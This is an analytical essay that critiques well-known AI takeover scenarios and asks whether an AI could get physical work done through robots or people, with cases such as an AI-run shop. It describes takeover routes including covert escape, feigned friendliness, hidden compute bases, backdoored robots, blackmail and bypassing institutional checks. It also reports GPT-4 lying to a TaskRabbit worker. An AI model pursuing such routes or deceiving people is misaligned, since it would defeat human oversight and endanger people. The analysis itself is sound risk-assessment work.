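A prediction that an AI will win by unnamed means is hard to refute, because showing that one method would fail rules out only that method. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a broader complaint about the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory is in practice unfalsifiable if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. They mainly discuss what AIs would want, but the complaint applies equally well to what AIs could do.

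Yudkowsky's answer for chess was that Kasparov might lose or draw, which would count against the belief that he is the better player. Similarly, a failed takeover by a superintelligence would count against the belief that it was bound to succeed. But anyone can test a prediction about chess in an afternoon and repeat the test, whereas there may be no one left to record the result if the prediction about takeover is right.

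Much therefore depends on whether weaker systems provide evidence first. Barnett and colleagues expect that they will. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through the same range between powerless and all-powerful, where people could see how much physical control each gain in ability brings. Yudkowsky and Soares stress a gap between an AI too weak to kill everyone and one that would succeed if it tried. People can learn less from the weaker AI if that gap is sharper.

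A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected that they accept only one kind of evidence. The objection has some merit, since people make reasonable judgements about a full-scale nuclear war without having had one, though they do so partly from tests of the bombs and missiles. The scientist Michael Nielsen, who takes the risk from AI seriously, thinks it is a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument either way. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he writes that the current arguments on both sides "aren't very good", and blames the difficulty of the problem more than the people working on it. Writers also have a reason to be vague, since a plan detailed enough to convince every sceptic might be usable for mass murder. That justifies omitting the details of a pathogen, but they could still explain who would run the power stations.

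Defenders can make a more testable argument by setting lower bounds on what an AI could do. They can start from what people have already done remotely and ask what an AI could do by the same means, instead of saying that it would think of something. Among the Nintil essayist's examples are two from 2021, when a meat-packing company paid $11 million after hackers had taken its American operations offline, and the operator of an American oil pipeline paid $5 million to get it running again. The essayist then rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement and any persuasion beyond that of the best human con artist, and imagines a company like Google whose staff share thoughts directly, remember whatever they like and think 100 times faster than other people. The essayist believes this would be enough to threaten humanity's existence, "if allowed enough time".

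Critics can examine this argument piece by piece, so it is much better than a promise that the AI will find a way. It is most convincing about theft and disruption, but these fall far short of useful control, as Stuxnet did.

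## What the best-known scenarios specify

Several writers have described an AI takeover through to its end, so we can check how much of the mechanism they specify. The best-known accounts are Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Holden Karnofsky's essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" (2022), the AI 2027 scenario (2025) and the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book (2025). Mueller says that every scenario ignores questions about power supplies, connections and rivals. We can test these accounts fairly with five similar questions: what the effectors are, who builds them, what supplies the energy and materials, what happens if people resist, and how long the takeover takes.

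### Bostrom's covert and overt phases

*Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarizes the four phases of a takeover scenario by Bostrom, a philosopher. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, it takes over most of that work and becomes superintelligent. Third, in the covert preparation phase, it draws up a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes its developers' control if it needs to. Fourth, in the overt implementation phase, it no longer needs to hide and carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

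Bostrom's scenario relies on six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. This definition assumes part of the conclusion. An AI that was more productive than the rest of the world economy would presumably control many machines or workers, and a sceptic wants to know how it got them. Technology research can produce the design of a weapon or a spacecraft, but someone still has to build it.

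Bostrom does say what would do the building. He borrows the first step from Yudkowsky's story of proteins ordered by mail, in which human laboratories unknowingly make the parts. Molecular machines then take over. In a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces, "nanotech factories and assemblers" cover the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing facilities and rocket launchers, "perhaps within days or weeks". This gives an effector, an energy source and a timescale. But covering the land alone with solar panels weighing 10 kilograms per square metre would take about 1.5 trillion tonnes of material, roughly 800 times the world's annual steel production. Machines that copy themselves might manage this, since their numbers would keep doubling, but then nearly the whole physical explanation depends on whether such machines are possible.

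Bostrom offers these details as an example and doesn't think his argument depends on them. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the chapter, quotes his view that we can conclude "without knowing anything about the detailed means" that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, as long as it had no equals and people had not prepared effective safeguards. Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the book's central argument as premises and a conclusion. One premise is that an early superintelligence has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. The argument therefore needs the superintelligence to have physical means, and the chapter on superpowers has to show that it would have them.

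The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that much greater intelligence would bring much greater power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. In a review quoted in the reading-group notes, Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans and had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. One of the group's members added that people 20,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are but had few of our abilities, because they lacked the technology that later generations accumulated. An AI would start with most of the written knowledge behind that technology, but it would not automatically have the machinery.

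### Karnofsky's population of copies

Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted an argument that would hold even if AI never became much more capable than people. In his essay on Cold Takes, each AI can do what a person working remotely can do, and the danger comes from how many of them there could be. Developers need far more computing to train a model than to run it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second:

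10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years of work

The amount of computing used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run on less of it, until there were billions of them.

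These figures are uncertain. Karnofsky's cost for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that number would reduce the total to 30 million copies. Using all of her central estimates would give more copies than he assumes, but at a later date. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. If that continues, it will be enough for 300 million researchers in about four years, so Karnofsky's number doesn't look extravagant.

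All of these workers, though, act only through computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilization over the internet. We should worry about such people, as he says, but they could act physically here only through people or machines they could hire, trick or take over.

He answers that the AIs would first secure a base. If they openly turned against people who could still shut down the servers, most of the AIs would be shut down, so they would need what he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies could buy the property and rent the servers in their own names. Or AIs on a company's machines could fake the signs of ordinary work and use the machines for themselves. AIs that already operated a government's drones might defend some territory or make a deal with the government. From the base, the AIs could recruit more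 allies, build factories, develop weapons, and get people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors.

Karnofsky also considers whether people could resist. The base would officially belong to a person, and its purpose could stay ambiguous for a long time. Later it might be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Once fighting began, AIs elsewhere would join in, and people would struggle to use their own servers and AI-controlled robots. He expects people to do most of the preparation themselves, because running huge numbers of AIs and connecting them to vehicles, robots and weapons is profitable. Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Even if people held back, a single escaped AI might hack its way onto some servers, recruit a few helpers and earn enough money to multiply.

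The essay covers channels and effectors well, and it shows that the argument doesn't need superintelligence or nanotechnology. It has almost nothing on supplies. A base that builds factories has to bring in steel, machine tools and fuel, and a suspicious government could stop the deliveries without attacking. Small countries may deter an invasion, but few could survive a complete blockade. Karnofsky also gives no timetable, which matters a good deal if the base is under siege.

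### AI 2027 and its special economic zones

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, partly agrees with the critics. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said that a lot of people had talked about AI takeover but were "not really gaming out what that would actually look like". He, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander wrote the scenario to fill that gap. The scenario has two endings. In the one they considered more likely, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027, and the AI's goals are not the ones its developers intended.

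The AI does not try to escape. Lifland explains that the leading companies own most of the powerful chips, so an escaped AI would fall behind those that stayed inside, and it would risk uniting people against it if anyone noticed. By staying and being useful, the AI is making the company's strategic decisions within months, and later many of the government's.

In the scenario, the physical build-up starts in 2028. The United States and China, each afraid of the other, create special economic zones where the AI plans the factories and the usual regulations don't apply. People who have lost their jobs work there for very high pay, following detailed instructions that the AI gives them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. They convert existing factories to make robots, much as countries converted car plants to make aircraft in the Second World War, and the robots then help build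 more factories, power plants and chip plants. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. They also make mining equipment and solar panels in advance, because they will eventually need more than the human economy can sell them. In 2030, when robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

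When the interviewer asked why a superintelligence would wait two years, Lifland replied that it wants to be extremely confident that it has a self-sufficient base, and that it loses very little by waiting. *Introducing AI 2027*, an announcement by one of the co-authors, likewise says that the AI could move against people as early as 2030, after it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Lifland admitted that the authors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, because keeping them alive would take few resources.

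AI 2027 comes much closer than the other accounts to specifying every step, so a critic can identify exactly which steps might fail. In the scenario, people hardly resist. Governments provide land and waive rules, and investors provide trillions of dollars, because they fear their rivals and trust the AI's advice. That may be realistic, but it makes the plan depend on a long series of political decisions going the AI's way. The plan would also be complicated by the presence of several equally capable companies. Lifland thinks people could probably use the other companies' AIs to watch for rogue systems, though he isn't sure that the companies would remain equally capable or that the other AIs would side with people.

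The speed is also open to challenge. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the sceptics' view that shortages of computing power will hold back AI, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories will hold back automation. Each must wait for the other, so the process takes decades. In AI 2027, the AI becomes superintelligent mainly through better software, before it has to build much, which removes the first delay. The factories still take time to build. The authors expect the zones to double in size in about a year even without outside trade, and they support this estimate mostly by comparison with car factories and living things.

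The forecasters have changed their dates several times. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and Lifland reported that his median for AGI later moved to about 2030. Forecasts then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The forecasts are about when AI will be able to do certain cognitive work, so changing their dates moves the start of the robot build-up without showing how long it would take.

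### The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI called Sable, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as an illustration, not a forecast. Sable gets copies of itself out of its developer's control and acquires money and computers. It has no robots at first, so it works through people, some of whom it pays and some of whom don't know whom they are working for. Eventually it releases an engineered disease, but it doesn't try to kill everyone because it still needs the human economy. The disease leaves the world short of workers and dependent on AI for treatment, so people give AI more computing power and put more robots to work. Once Sable has become far more intelligent, it designs molecular machines that can replace human industry, and people die as those machines use up the planet.

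MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* lists features that MIRI expects in artificial superintelligence (ASI) takeover scenarios generally. The AI would act covertly, improving its software and acquiring more and better hardware, until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. MIRI presents concrete scenarios to counter the assumption that governments would have time to respond.

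The Sable story deals more fully with the AI's dependence on people than Bostrom's does. In its middle part, the AI uses effectors that already exist, and the story gives a reason why people would hand over more of the work. But it ends as Bostrom's does, with molecular machines that solve the problems of labour, materials and energy together. The story is complete only if such machines could do this. If they could not, the AI would be dangerous but would still need miners and electricians.

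### How growth models put physical work in

Economists who expect AI to transform the economy don't have to explain how it would defeat anyone, but they do need something to do the physical work. In standard growth models, machines and workers complement each other, so adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. Trammell and Korinek ask what would happen if machines could substitute for all labour. Their simplest case is a single equation:

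*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *Y* is output per year, *K* is the stock of machines, *A* is how much each machine produces, *L* is the number of workers and *B* is how much each worker produces. Since the economy can use its output to make more machines, Trammell and Korinek read *A* as "how many machines a machine can build per year".

Because the equation adds the two terms, machines can produce *AK* even if *L* is zero. Suppose the economy reinvests a fraction *s* of its output and a fraction *d* of its machines wear out each year. The stock of machines then grows by *s*(*AK* + *BL*) − *dK* a year. When machines do nearly all the work, *BL* hardly matters and the growth rate is close to *sA* − *d*. If each machine can build one more machine a year, the economy reinvests 40% of its output and 10% of machines wear out, growth is about 30% a year, and output doubles in less than three years without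 any new inventions.

Workers' share of output is *BL* / (*AK* + *BL*), which falls towards zero. If machines and workers each produce half of output at the start, workers produce one-eleventh once there are ten times as many machines. Growth speeds up further if *A* rises too. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Limited natural resources slow this down less than one might expect, because they account for less than 5% of income today. When Trammell and Korinek add a fixed supply of land with a 5% share, long-run growth is the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. With progress of 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year. With capital's share at about a third, as it is today, the divisor is two-thirds and growth is 1.5%. They accept that resources may eventually become a tighter limit, but expect a substantial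 period of accelerating growth first.

They also argue that machines able to do all work would come into use without a sudden breakthrough. As long as someone can build such machines at some price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. In their model, with capital receiving a third of income, companies start buying once equipment per worker is worth more than half as much as a robot that can replace a worker. If the robot cost $1 million, that point would come at $500,000 of equipment per worker. The argument is sound within the model, but it assumes that the robot is possible and provides no way to estimate when anyone will know how to make one.

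The growth models don't explain how machines would do the physical work. The equation assumes that machines can do everything workers do, including mining, wiring and repairs, and represents all of that with one number, *A*. In the example above, *A* was 1. If *A* were below 0.25, machines on their own would wear out faster than they could build replacements, and the equation would produce no explosion.

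AGI is an ability to do cognitive work, so it resembles another case that Trammell and Korinek consider, in which AI automates research but production still needs people. Its results are much less clear. On one standard estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, automating research alone would not sustain exponential growth with a constant population, let alone explosive growth, although growth could briefly be rapid at first. Trammell and Korinek write that the economy would ultimately need "a growing supply of hands to build these chips". They think explosive growth is still possible if automated research is easy to run in parallel, or if chip and software research keeps giving unusually high returns.

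Automated researchers might also invent the machines that take over production. Trammell and Korinek expect them to make this happen sooner, and write that automating computer-based work could "potentially" provide the basis for automating everything else. The paper leaves open how that would happen, which is the step critics want explained. In the economic data so far, machines and workers still complement each other, and the supply chains for robots and computer equipment show little evidence that machines are starting to drive growth by themselves. Trammell and Korinek add that such data might give little warning of a very sudden change.

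### Where the blanks are

Some of the best-known scenarios do explain how an AI would act in the physical world. Karnofsky, AI 2027, and Yudkowsky and Soares all name means that exist today, and AI 2027 also describes, with dates, how an AI would use them to build an industrial base. In the table below, "specified" means the account gives a concrete answer someone could check or dispute, and "sketched" means it names something without saying how it would work or how much would be needed.

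| Account | Effectors | Who builds them | Energy and materials | If people resist | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Sketched: molecular assemblers | Sketched: laboratories make the first parts, then assemblers copy themselves | Sketched: solar panels and reactors, but no source of materials | Specified: hides until it is too strong, may then kill people | Sketched: days or weeks for the final construction only |
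| Karnofsky | Specified: human allies, drones, robots | Sketched: people at first, then factories at the base | Absent | Specified: a hidden or defended base, threats | Absent |
| AI 2027 | Specified: workers under AI direction, then robots | Specified: workers in converted factories, then robots | Sketched: power plants, solar panels and mining equipment, without quantities | Specified: governments consent, and later can't refuse | Specified: 2028 to 2030 |
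| Yudkowsky and Soares | Specified at first: people and robots; sketched later: molecular machines | Sketched: the human economy, then molecular machines | Sketched: the same | Specified: secrecy, then dependence on AI | Sketched |
| Growth model with full automation | Absent: "machines" | Absent: assumed in *A* | Sketched: a small share for natural resources | Absent | Sketched: depends on *A* |

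No account fully specifies energy, materials or upkeep. AI 2027 includes chip plants, and Sable waits until it can do without people, but none of the accounts describes how worn-out parts would be replaced in an economy with no human workers.

The accounts are most detailed while people are still doing the physical work. A company that makes robots already has suppliers, a power contract and a maintenance crew, so a writer who puts an AI in charge of it can leave these out without making the story less plausible. Once the people are gone, the writer has to explain how their work gets done, and the accounts turn to molecular machines or to a robot economy described mainly by its size.

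## Whether AI could get physical work done through people

An AI that could get people to do its physical work would need no new hardware. The world has more than three billion workers who can do manual work and use their own judgement. Most have a phone, and some have their own vehicle. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* opens with the question "How could they possibly take over the world if they’re just chatbots?" The article describes a San Francisco shop where an AI manager hired two clerks, which answers a small part of that question.

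AI-directed human labour is physical work by people whose tasks an AI plans, explains and checks. The direction is open if the workers, and whoever is legally responsible for them, know that an AI is giving the instructions and what the work is for. It is covert if the AI hides either its role or the purpose of the work. Open direction could change an economy a great deal, and employers might welcome it if it raised output. An AI that meant to take over would have to hide at least its purpose until people could no longer stop it.

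### Four ways to direct people

An AI could hire contractors for single jobs, run a firm with employees, hold authority that an institution has delegated to it, or persuade or coerce people who owe it nothing. Each route has different requirements, and different people could interfere with it.

| Form | What the AI needs | Who can refuse or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring contractors | Money and a way to pay it; instructions that a stranger can follow; a photo, receipt or inspection to check the work | The contractor, who can turn down an odd job; the marketplace or bank, which can close the account |
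| Running a firm | Capital; a legal entity that can sign leases, employ people and hold permits; daily supervision | Employees, who see the business every day; owners, landlords, suppliers and inspectors |
| Delegated authority | An official role, or a boss who habitually approves its advice; access to records and the chain of command | The officials who delegated the authority; subordinates who receive a strange order; auditors and courts |
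| Persuading or coercing | Trust, attention or something to threaten with; secrecy, in most cases of coercion | The target, who can ignore the request, ask a friend or call the police |

An AI has no legal standing to own a company or employ anyone, so a person or an organization has to sign for it, knowingly or not. It would also need money to pay workers. At $30 an hour, a full-time worker costs about $60,000 a year, so $1 billion would pay for nearly 17,000 people for a year. That is enough to staff several large factories, but it wouldn't also cover their supplies.

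### Contractors hired by software

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI. The model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, but the testers suggested TaskRabbit, supplied the account and operated the browser, which the model could not do. The job also took place entirely on a screen, so the test is better evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a person than that it could get physical work done through one.

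RentAHuman is a marketplace where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools) are meant to hire people. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes people offering to make deliveries, take photos or attend events for AI agents that can't do these things themselves. The agents search the profiles and assign tasks through a software interface, and they pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to an ordinary currency.

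The early results were poor. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports the founder's claim that the site had 10,000 users within 48 hours, but adds that the whole thing was probably a joke. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* cites a later claim of more than 70,000 registered people, though researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. About 70 agents were connected to the site. One task offered $40 for collecting a package from a post office, and 30 people applied, but nobody completed it. The Ars Technica reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing.

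If these figures are roughly right, AI agents had no trouble finding willing people. But few agents had work to offer, and having 30 applicants didn't get the package collected. A client still has to choose somebody, explain the job, and find out whether it was done. Human clients do this almost without thinking, often with a phone call or two. Good instructions and checking matter more on a large project, because a missing part can delay everyone waiting for it.

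RentAHuman has since joined the start-up programme Y Combinator, where it describes paid data collection for AI and robotics firms and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. It says both help it learn how agents recover from operational failures. Data collection is an easier test of this kind of hiring than a laundromat, because the product is a file that the client can check on a computer.

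### A shop with an AI manager

The best-documented case of an AI with employees is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety by letting AI systems run real businesses, opened it in April 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the company signed a three-year lease and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a budget of $100,000, a company card and a connection to the internet. Luna's job was to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

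People helped with the parts that needed legal standing. SFist (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the company helped with the lease and Luna sometimes struggled with permits. Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but got one of its two new employees to come in at the last minute. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists the following after 13 days of business: consignment deals with local artists, a book club, and vendors who had stopped replying.

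In the summer, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Accounts differ on how much of the decision was Luna's. Stan writes that Luna had drawn up an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. IT之家's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in TIME, adds that Luna first suggested a formal warning and chose dismissal only after someone at the company said repeated conversations with the employee had failed. Andon Labs calls this the first known case of a language model making the final decision to fire someone as a manager. But without the company's prompting, the employee would presumably have kept the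 job longer. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

The shop has also lost money. Its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, about $7,800 a month. At that rate, the remaining money would last about eight more months. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter had to buy a soda from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was at the counter. Luna misheard the brand name Olipop and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

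The same page quotes the clerk, Felix, as telling the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store". When Luna sends him to the back of the shop, he sometimes stays at the front because nobody else would be watching it. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to remove what it takes to be a coaster from the floor, but the object is a built-in electrical cover. Felix still considers Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

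These failures are small, but they show how much a competent employee adds to an instruction. Felix can see that what Luna calls a coaster is an electrical cover, so he doesn't try to pull it out of the floor and the mistake has no consequences. An AI that directs people gets their judgement as well as their physical labour, which makes working through people much easier than working through simple machines. The people also keep deciding which orders make sense.

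Andon Labs tried the same thing with a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona. Fortune (2026) describes how the lead agent in such a business passes purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents. To find a barista, Mona posted the job, screened applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. PYMNTS covered the café enthusiastically after two weeks in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). However, the café doesn't seem to have made a profit. The *‘tech economics’ directory* on the essayist Gwern's website lists an Andon Labs report entitled *Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café*.

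These results may overstate or understate how well AI can run a shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing for Andon Labs, and the publicity may have brought in applicants and customers that an ordinary shop would not get. But selling books and candles on an expensive street is hard for people too, and Sonnet 4.6 was far from the best model available by the time of the dismissal. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* from December 2026 shows that the shop's tablet now names Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand, but warns against letting the awkwardness distract from how quickly AI is improving.

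The legal arrangement matters more than the lost money. Andon Labs employs everyone at the shop and guarantees their pay and legal protections. The company says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. This is a sensible protection for the staff, but it also means that Andon Labs could quickly withdraw any authority Luna has. An AI could really control a firm only if the owner was absent, deceived or in favour of the AI being in control.

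### Authority borrowed from an institution

An AI with a position in a government department, an army or a large company could use the institution's existing workforce, which already follows instructions, as well as its buildings, vehicles and budget. The AI in AI 2027 gets land and factories this way. It advises leaders, who come to rely on it and give the orders.

Such an AI would have the limits of the office it held, just as a chief executive can't simply order scientists to make nerve gas. Staff who would promptly carry out a routine order would question an order like that, report it or resign. Institutions also separate powers on purpose, so the person who orders a payment is often not the person who releases it. An AI might get around this if several departments used copies of it, since the same system could then both order a payment and release it.

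The SFGate reporter complained that Luna still needs people to "rubber stamp" its decisions, but that kind of approval is weak protection. Someone who approves an AI's recommendations 500 times without finding a mistake will probably read the next one less carefully. An AI could come to direct a lot of physical work this way without anyone deciding to put it in charge. It is hard to tell how far this has already gone in real institutions, because an order drafted by software looks the same as one drafted by a human assistant.

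### Persuasion and threats

An AI may not need money or a position if people want to do as it asks. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives some examples. Many users demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI switched it off, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less. AI agents have planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. Another language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

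Yudkowsky and Soares stress that neither GPT-4o nor the model behind the parade was trying to influence a crowd, and ask what a smart AI that did try could achieve. It could presumably achieve much more. But turning up for a free parade is one of the easiest things to ask of people, since it is legal, takes an evening and sounds like fun. Those who came went home when nothing happened. The users who wanted GPT-4o back put pressure on a company, which is closer to real power, but they were asking for something they already enjoyed. Both cases are very different from getting 200 people to work 12-hour shifts in a chemical plant.

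People can also persuade the AI. Andon Labs handled the hardware and software for an AI-powered vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked the AI into giving away its inventory. An AI that takes instructions from strangers, or believes what they tell it, can lose control of its own resources before it gains control of anyone else's. This should become less of a problem as models improve, but an AI that works through people will still have to listen to them, even though some will lie to it.

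Coercion works better for getting one important act than for getting steady work. A blackmailed technician might open a door or copy a key. The technician then has a strong reason to go to the police, and the AI has to keep up the threat for as long as it needs help. Human criminals keep up such threats against small numbers of people whom they can watch closely and hurt. An AI could watch more people through their phones, but it would need someone else to hurt them.

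### The tenfold estimate

The cases so far are about whether people will do what an AI asks, but the economic effect depends more on how much better they would work under its direction. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace human workers. *The industrial explosion*, a version of the note on an online forum, says this could happen "within a few years". If that means five years, output would grow by about 58% a year.

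Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers who wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI can follow what they do and advise each of them in real time. The AI could use the same data to improve whole factories and to adjust the plans for a large project as soon as anyone fell behind. Since this requires progress only in cognitive work, they expect it to come before fully automated factories. They also expect AI to have taken over much office work by then, leaving many people free for manual jobs.

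The estimate is the product of three factors:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run organizations) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

Davidson and Hadshar round this down to about 10. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

| Factor | Data behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: 2 | US labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour; the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average | Takes the top of the range and applies it to everyone |
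| Organizations: 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | AI may not be able to copy what makes a top firm productive |
| More manual workers: 2 | None; the note says that it "could easily be another 2X" | Assumes that enough people move, and that they have tools and materials |

The figure for workers is plausible but generous. The pay data are weak evidence for it, because $26 is only a third more than the middle of the range, and pay also depends on location and bargaining. The studies of output within firms are better evidence, but bringing every worker up to the level of the best would mean removing differences in strength, experience and interest in the job, as well as knowledge. AI can supply knowledge, and perhaps some encouragement. In defence of their figure, Davidson and Hadshar note that AI direction might make people more productive than today's best workers,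 and that they don't add a separate factor for this.

The figure for organizations contributes most to the total. Productivity varies a lot between firms in the same industry. In a group of eight Danish industries, a firm at the 90th percentile was on average 3.27 times as productive as one at the 10th. Allowing for differences between their workers reduced this only to 2.68, so the first two factors probably don't double-count much of the gain. But the ratio compares a very good firm with a bad one. If the spread is proportionally even on both sides of the middle, the very good firm is only about 1.8 times as productive as the typical one (the square root of 3.27). A firm may also owe its lead to a new machine, a good site or a strong brand, which better planning won't give its competitors. Andon Market provides no evidence yet that an AI manager runs things better than a person would.

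The figure for extra manual workers is the weakest, because no data support it. Doubling the manual workforce is arithmetically possible in rich countries, where most people work in services, but harder in countries where most people already do manual work. The new workers would also need equipment. If capital earns a third of income, as in Trammell and Korinek's standard case, doubling the number of workers without adding equipment raises output by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 1.6. Binder thinks it plausible that more people would move into factories during an early boom in building robots, because making physical goods would suddenly pay better. This supports the claim that the manual workforce would grow, but not the figure for how much.

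Multiplying 1.5 for workers, 1.8 for organizations and 1.6 for extra hands gives about 4.3. Even that increase, spread over five years, would mean growth of about 34% a year, several times faster than any large economy has sustained. It would also need roughly four times as much copper, steel and electricity, except where better management reduced waste. Mines and power stations take years to build, so a few years looks too short to reach either figure, however good the instructions are.

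### Coaching novices in a laboratory

A more direct test of the first factor is to give people an AI adviser and see whether they do better at physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial that did this. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best language models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025.

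The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The group with AI help did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that could have been chance. A later statistical analysis of all the tasks together estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, but the range of uncertainty included no improvement.

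Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down, such as how to hold an instrument steady or recognize a healthy sample. A chatbot helps least with this kind of knowledge when it can't see what the person is doing, and a novice may not know what to ask. Davidson and Hadshar instead envision a system that watches people continuously and warns them before they make a mistake. The models in the trial are also more than a year old. So the trial doesn't refute their estimate, but it does show that giving willing people access to a large store of written knowledge can help them less than one might expect.

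This also matters for AI takeover, because one of Yudkowsky and Soares's routes needs only a couple of laboratory assistants. Novices using 2025 models would probably have failed at the lab work. Trained assistants would do better, but they would also be more likely to understand what they were making.

### Open and covert direction

Nearly everything in these cases happened openly. People who sign up to RentAHuman know that the client may be software, and Felix talks to reporters about his boss. This suggests that many people don't much mind taking orders from an AI if the work is ordinary and they get paid. An employer that wanted to use AI managers would probably have more trouble with the managers' mistakes than with the staff.

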